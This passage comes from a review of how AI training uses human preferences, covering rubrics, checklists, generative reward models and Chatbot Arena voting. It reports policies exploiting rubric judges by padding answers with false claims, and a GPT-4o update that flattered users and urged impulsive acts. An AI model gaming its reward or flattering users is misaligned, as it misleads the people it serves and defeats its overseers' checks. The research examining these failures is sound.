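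A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 55.92% less squared error than one trained with DPO on the choices alone. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts carry real information. But part of the gap comes from the comparison itself, because only one model had learned to predict amounts, and an overconfident model can have a larger squared error than one that predicts zero for every pair.

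A smaller experiment tested the theory more directly. Labellers judged three prompts on which two models differed and then said which model they preferred overall. The researchers used the judgements to choose a mix of the two models. Training on amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90% of 401 trials, compared with 83% for DPO. The methods disagreed in 48 trials, where the figures were 92% and 33%. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, which may have exaggerated the difference.

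They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset:

| | DPO on choices | Training on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy where responses differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy where responses differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on amounts was less accurate on style and somewhat more accurate on substance, as Whitfill and Slocum intended. Both models' overall accuracy was close to chance, and both lost the great majority of their Arena-Hard comparisons with GPT-4. The higher win rate is encouraging, but the researchers give no margin of error for it. The advantage in weighted accuracy ranged from 4 to 28 points when they varied the strength of the KL penalty, so its size is less certain than its direction.

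### Whether money is a fair scale

If a person values one improvement at $5, it should be worth as much to them as five improvements they value at $1 each, at least while the sums are small compared with their income. Ratings on a five-point scale don't add up this way. The labellers never paid, but Whitfill and Slocum cite research that found no major difference between stated and real payments. Some labellers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in money, and the dataset includes both kinds of answer. Setting a price can still draw people's attention to different features than making a choice does, as it did in the experiments with gambles.

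Comparing amounts between people is harder, because a dollar means more to a poor student than to a rich one. The students who need grant information most might offer the least for it. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which gives every labeller the same overall influence. This removes the effect of income, but it also removes real differences in how much people have at stake, so someone who cares a great deal about every answer would look the same as someone who hardly cares about any.

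Whitfill and Slocum partly avoid this problem because they aim to satisfy a single developer, not to balance the interests of a population. The labellers then only have to share the developer's priorities, but it is uncertain whether they do. Only one person labelled each training pair, and in a separate check the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time. Labellers who name a price for correcting dangerous medical advice are also not the people the advice would harm.

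### Ratings of separate qualities

A developer can ask what is better about a response, rather than how much better it is overall. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one network both to predict ordinary comparisons and to rate responses on the separate qualities recorded in HelpSteer2. Its best version, built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, scored 76.0 on the dataset its comparisons came from, compared with 73.8 for the next-best method. On an unfamiliar benchmark, it scored 83.2, compared with 79.6. The ratings seem to have given the network a better internal representation of responses, which helps with coverage. However, they require more labelling and describe only the qualities chosen in advance.

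### Reward models that write before they score

A written critique can mention whatever matters for a particular response. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model learns features that preferred responses usually have, such as detail or politeness, and rewards them even where they are irrelevant. Generative reward models instead produce written judgements. Some write out their reasoning before giving a score or verdict, so the judgement can take into account what the prompt requires.

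*GRAM* (2025) compared the two designs and found that the ordinary reward model was more accurate on new pairs from its training dataset, while the generative one was more accurate on RewardBench. DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model described in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques the response in light of them and then gives a score. It can repeat this several times and combine the scores by voting, which improves its judgements but multiplies the computation.

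*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists results for three 27-billion-parameter reward models on the same benchmarks. These include PPE, which has one part based on human preferences and another based on correct answers, and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE, preferences | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
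| Bradley–Terry | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud, critique then score | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, principles and critique | 86.9 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

DeepSeek-GRM had the highest average, but the Bradley–Terry model did best on both parts of PPE. Its 7-point lead on correctness is surprising, since written reasoning should help most there. A critique can evidently sound sensible and still end in the wrong score. It also can't supply context missing from the prompt.

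### A rubric, step by step

A rubric sets the criteria for judging a response before anyone sees it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions.

They began with a question and a reference answer. A stronger language model turned these into a list of 7 to 20 criteria, each marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy then wrote 16 responses to the question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against the list. In the simplest version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is

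$$\frac{\text{total weight of the criteria met}}{\text{total weight of all the criteria}}$$

with weights of 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and a response misses only the important one, its reward is $2.2/2.9 \approx 0.76$. Reinforcement learning then uses these rewards in the usual way. In another version, which worked better, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

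On 1,000 held-out questions from HealthBench, a policy trained on the judge's ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score to 31.7%. Policies trained with rubrics scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer, 35.9% when they were written with one, and 34.8% when human experts wrote them. Much of the gain therefore came from the reference answers, which supplied expert knowledge of what each question called for.

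The comparison was with AI judges that give ratings, so it doesn't show that rubrics beat Bradley–Terry reward models. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so the policy may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores highly. A smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, is less open to this objection.

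### Checklists against reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) directly compared checklists with reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read several responses of varying quality to each instruction and write a checklist of the ways a response could fail. The same model then graded pairs of the policy's responses on every item. Where possible, a small program also checked requirements such as including a certain word. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them with DPO. They repeated the process with two reward models choosing the winners, and with the 72-billion-parameter judge grading without a checklist.

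| Benchmark | Before training | Skywork 27B | ArmoRM 8B | Judge alone | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 72.5 | 68.0 | 70.2 | 68.9 | 72.6 |
| FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 36.2 | 41.5 | 38.1 | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | 42.8 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 48.4 |

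Checklists did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether a model follows detailed instructions, but Skywork did better on the last two, which cover general requests. Every method except checklists made the policy worse on at least one row, though the gain from checklists on IFEval was negligible. The same judge did much worse without a checklist, so the judge's size can't explain the result.

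Checklists were worse than both reward models at predicting preferences on RewardBench, especially on safety, where they scored 71.4% compared with 93.0% for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues say their method is no substitute for safety training. Grading 130,000 instructions also took about four days on eight high-end graphics processors. Sampling 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half but made the gains on FollowBench less consistent.

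Neither method fully addresses the criticisms about context and strength. Criteria drawn from an instruction cover its requirements, but the judge can't learn from them that a user is poor or a beginner unless the instruction says so. Weights show which criteria matter most within a prompt, but Gunjal and colleagues scale every prompt's reward to the same range, so a perfect medical answer gets the same reward as a perfectly spelled birthday greeting. Viswanathan and colleagues discard even more information, since they reduce the weighted scores to a winner and a loser before training. Rubrics help more with coverage, because a judge can apply the same criteria to new responses as the policy changes.

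### When a policy exploits the rubric

A policy can exploit a judge that applies the rubric badly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, a panel of three leading models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as passing a response that met only half of a two-part criterion.

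A better judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the model it started from. When given the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

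The weighting of the rubrics may explain these results. About 90% of the weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. With this weighting, a policy can raise its score by adding material, and the responses grew longer and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the rubrics, and the panel that judged overall quality consisted of AI models with their own biases.

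The damage seems to depend on the task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also found that training on rubrics for medical consultations produced answers four times as long, and that two AI judges given no rubric preferred the untrained model. In dialogue and writing, however, both judges preferred the trained model.

Several papers propose remedies for weaknesses in rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy can't adapt to one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to errors in the policy's own answers, much as on-policy comparisons correct a reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) learns the criteria's weights from rankings, so developers don't have to set them by hand. On responses from two of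 three language models, its rubric-based reward model's rankings matched those of ordinary reward models about as closely as the ordinary models' rankings matched one another. Weights learned this way are easier to inspect, but because they come from rankings, they have the limits of ordinal feedback.

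## Records of deployed systems

Most of the training experiments so far used small models and AI judges. Live products have millions of real users, but developers often change several things in one update and publish few details, so it is harder to tell what caused a failure.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

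OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

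A user who gives a thumbs-up rates a single answer without seeing an alternative, and chooses whether to rate it at all. This is not a pairwise comparison, so the episode is evidence about training on short-run approval in general. OpenAI doesn't say what its primary reward signal was. If it came from comparisons, as in classic RLHF, then comparisons had been restraining the flattery, and the episode would partly count in their favour.

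Comparisons played a clearer part in the testing. Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. Such tests track thumbs ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the model, but OpenAI gives no separate result for the side-by-side comparisons, so outsiders cannot tell whether those comparisons also missed the sycophancy. Offline tests also looked good, but none that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

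Someone who is told that an impulsive plan is brave may like the answer immediately and regret the plan a month later. An on-the-spot choice between two answers can fail to reflect that regret just as easily as a thumbs-up can, and collecting more such choices wouldn't help. How much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI has reported no test that removed this signal and kept the other changes. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good.

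### What wins votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is the largest public source of pairwise votes. Its operators, first called LMSYS, then LMArena and now Arena, had evaluated more than 400 models by April 2025 (LMArena, 2025). Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, while paid labellers often have to guess what someone else wanted. However, the record of the vote does not include what the voter wanted.

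To measure how style affects votes, the operators add it to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is each model's strength, $z$ is the standardised difference between the two answers in some feature, such as length, and $\gamma$ is the weight of that feature. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the weight was 0.249 for length and 0.031 or less for each of headers, lists and bold text. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 28% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to 56%. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

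These are correlations, and LMSYS points out that a longer answer may win because it is better, for example because it shows the reasoning behind a solution. Similarly, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 63.7% of the time, but the weights for tone were small once the analysis accounted for length, formatting and the model that wrote the answer. The number of emoji made almost no difference.

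A French study that measured more features got different results. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a government-run site for comparing AI models. A one-standard-deviation difference in variety of vocabulary went with 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for bold text and 8.3% for length. Correcting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. Many models have similar scores, so even a small correction can move them many places. The extra features barely improved predictions of individual votes. A statistical model based on which AI wrote each answer and how it was formatted predicted 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and language features raised this to 64.2%. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the corrected ranking with outside benchmarks, they found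 no evidence that it measured capability better than the uncorrected one, and they recommend publishing both.

Citations are a better test of whether voters reward appearance, because a researcher can check whether a source supports the claim. *Search Arena* (2025), which studied votes on AI systems that search the web, found that irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (weights of 0.27 and 0.29). *SciArena* (2025), which studied votes on answers to questions about scientific literature, found a positive weight for supporting citations and a negative one for irrelevant ones. Its weight for length was also lower, at 0.141 against 0.33 in *Search Arena*. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found that people judging research answers preferred fewer citations in total and penalised mismatches between the text and the reference list. A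 reward model trained on the Search Arena votes could learn to favour answers padded with citations, while one trained on the scientific votes could learn not to. The sites differ in their questions and their voters, so it is unclear which explains the different results.

Arena votes provide only weak evidence of great disagreement between individuals. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 active users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo ratings calculated from the same votes. These users had submitted an average of 59 different prompts each. With up to 20 models to rank, each model would have appeared in only about six of a typical user's votes, so much of the apparent disagreement could be noise. Ranking the models from each half of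 a user's votes and comparing the two rankings would help show how much.

### Private tests and selective release

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited two million Chatbot Arena votes covering 243 models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 private versions and Google 10.

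Publishing only the best-scoring version of a model is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models instead of answers, and it can over-optimise in the same way. Part of each score is luck, and the version with the highest score has probably been lucky. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, but a company that publishes only the better score still benefits from the error. The standard error of these scores is about 10 points, so the best-scoring of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it is.

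The two sides disagree about the size of the advantage in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objects that the simulation assumes an arbitrary spread between versions, and puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. New votes do remove the effect of luck, but not a real advantage with Arena's voters. The dispute over that advantage is about what the ranking is for. Arena considers it good if testing helps a company find the version people like best, while Singh and colleagues worry that such a version may suit Arena's voters and prompts better than it suits other uses.

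"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether training on data from Arena mainly helps a model on Arena-like prompts. It compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on example answers with different shares of Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a similar Llama model on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, slipped from 66.5% to 65.9%. Data from one source can therefore help a great deal on similar prompts without helping elsewhere. Arena points out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would gain with human voters.

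Arena's prompts are partly predictable from month to month, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Over longer periods they change considerably, with Russian prompts growing from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A fixed set of votes from 2023 would therefore represent later users poorly. The shift can also distort the ranking, because Arena retires older models, whose scores then rest on votes about an earlier mix of tasks. When Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

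Some of the dispute about access to data comes from different definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share of the leaderboard and said the correct share was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' estimate of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding their figure for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. They also estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the data.

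Arena has since changed some of its practices. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) lists new filters for repeated prompts and for users with anomalous voting patterns. It also lists a "preliminary" label for models that companies tested privately before release, which remains until enough new votes arrive. The April 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allow companies to test several private versions and withdraw them.

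### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the Arena leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model (announcement reproduced in Willison, *Llama 4*, 2025). That version ranked second. A different version, which Meta released for download, ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoji.

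Meta denied training on test sets. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta told The Verge it experiments with many versions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

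Length and formatting explain only part of the gap between the two versions, since correcting for them moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. The rest could come from tone, better answers or anything else voters noticed. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models have nearly the same score. None of these accounts explains how Meta tuned the experimental version, so the case is weak evidence about training on a fixed set of comparisons. It is better evidence that a high rank in pairwise votes may not carry over to another version of the same model.

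### Where comparisons enter current models

Developers now combine comparisons with other signals. OpenAI first trains its models on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The rewards depend on whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles for its models. A developer can reward an answer for being correct or following written principles without asking anyone which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much each signal counts or which signals come from comparisons.

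Smaller developers have described their methods in more detail. Beam's developers kept comparisons and added ratings. Rufus-Air's developers used no preference labels, but they scored their model's answers with Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on millions of preference pairs. A policy can therefore depend heavily on fixed comparison data without being trained on any pairs directly.

Comparisons also influence which model a company releases, as in OpenAI's A/B tests. Companies had run more than 300 evaluations of unreleased models on Arena by April 2025. Arena gives these companies conversation data from the tests to help them improve their models. Scale AI runs a similar ranking. Its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes corrections for length, formatting and loading time, since people may prefer an answer that arrives sooner.

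Outsiders can seldom tell why a developer changed its training practice. A company that replaces comparisons with checked answers, rubrics or written principles may have run into the problems that critics describe. It may also want to spend less on labellers, or to train more on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.
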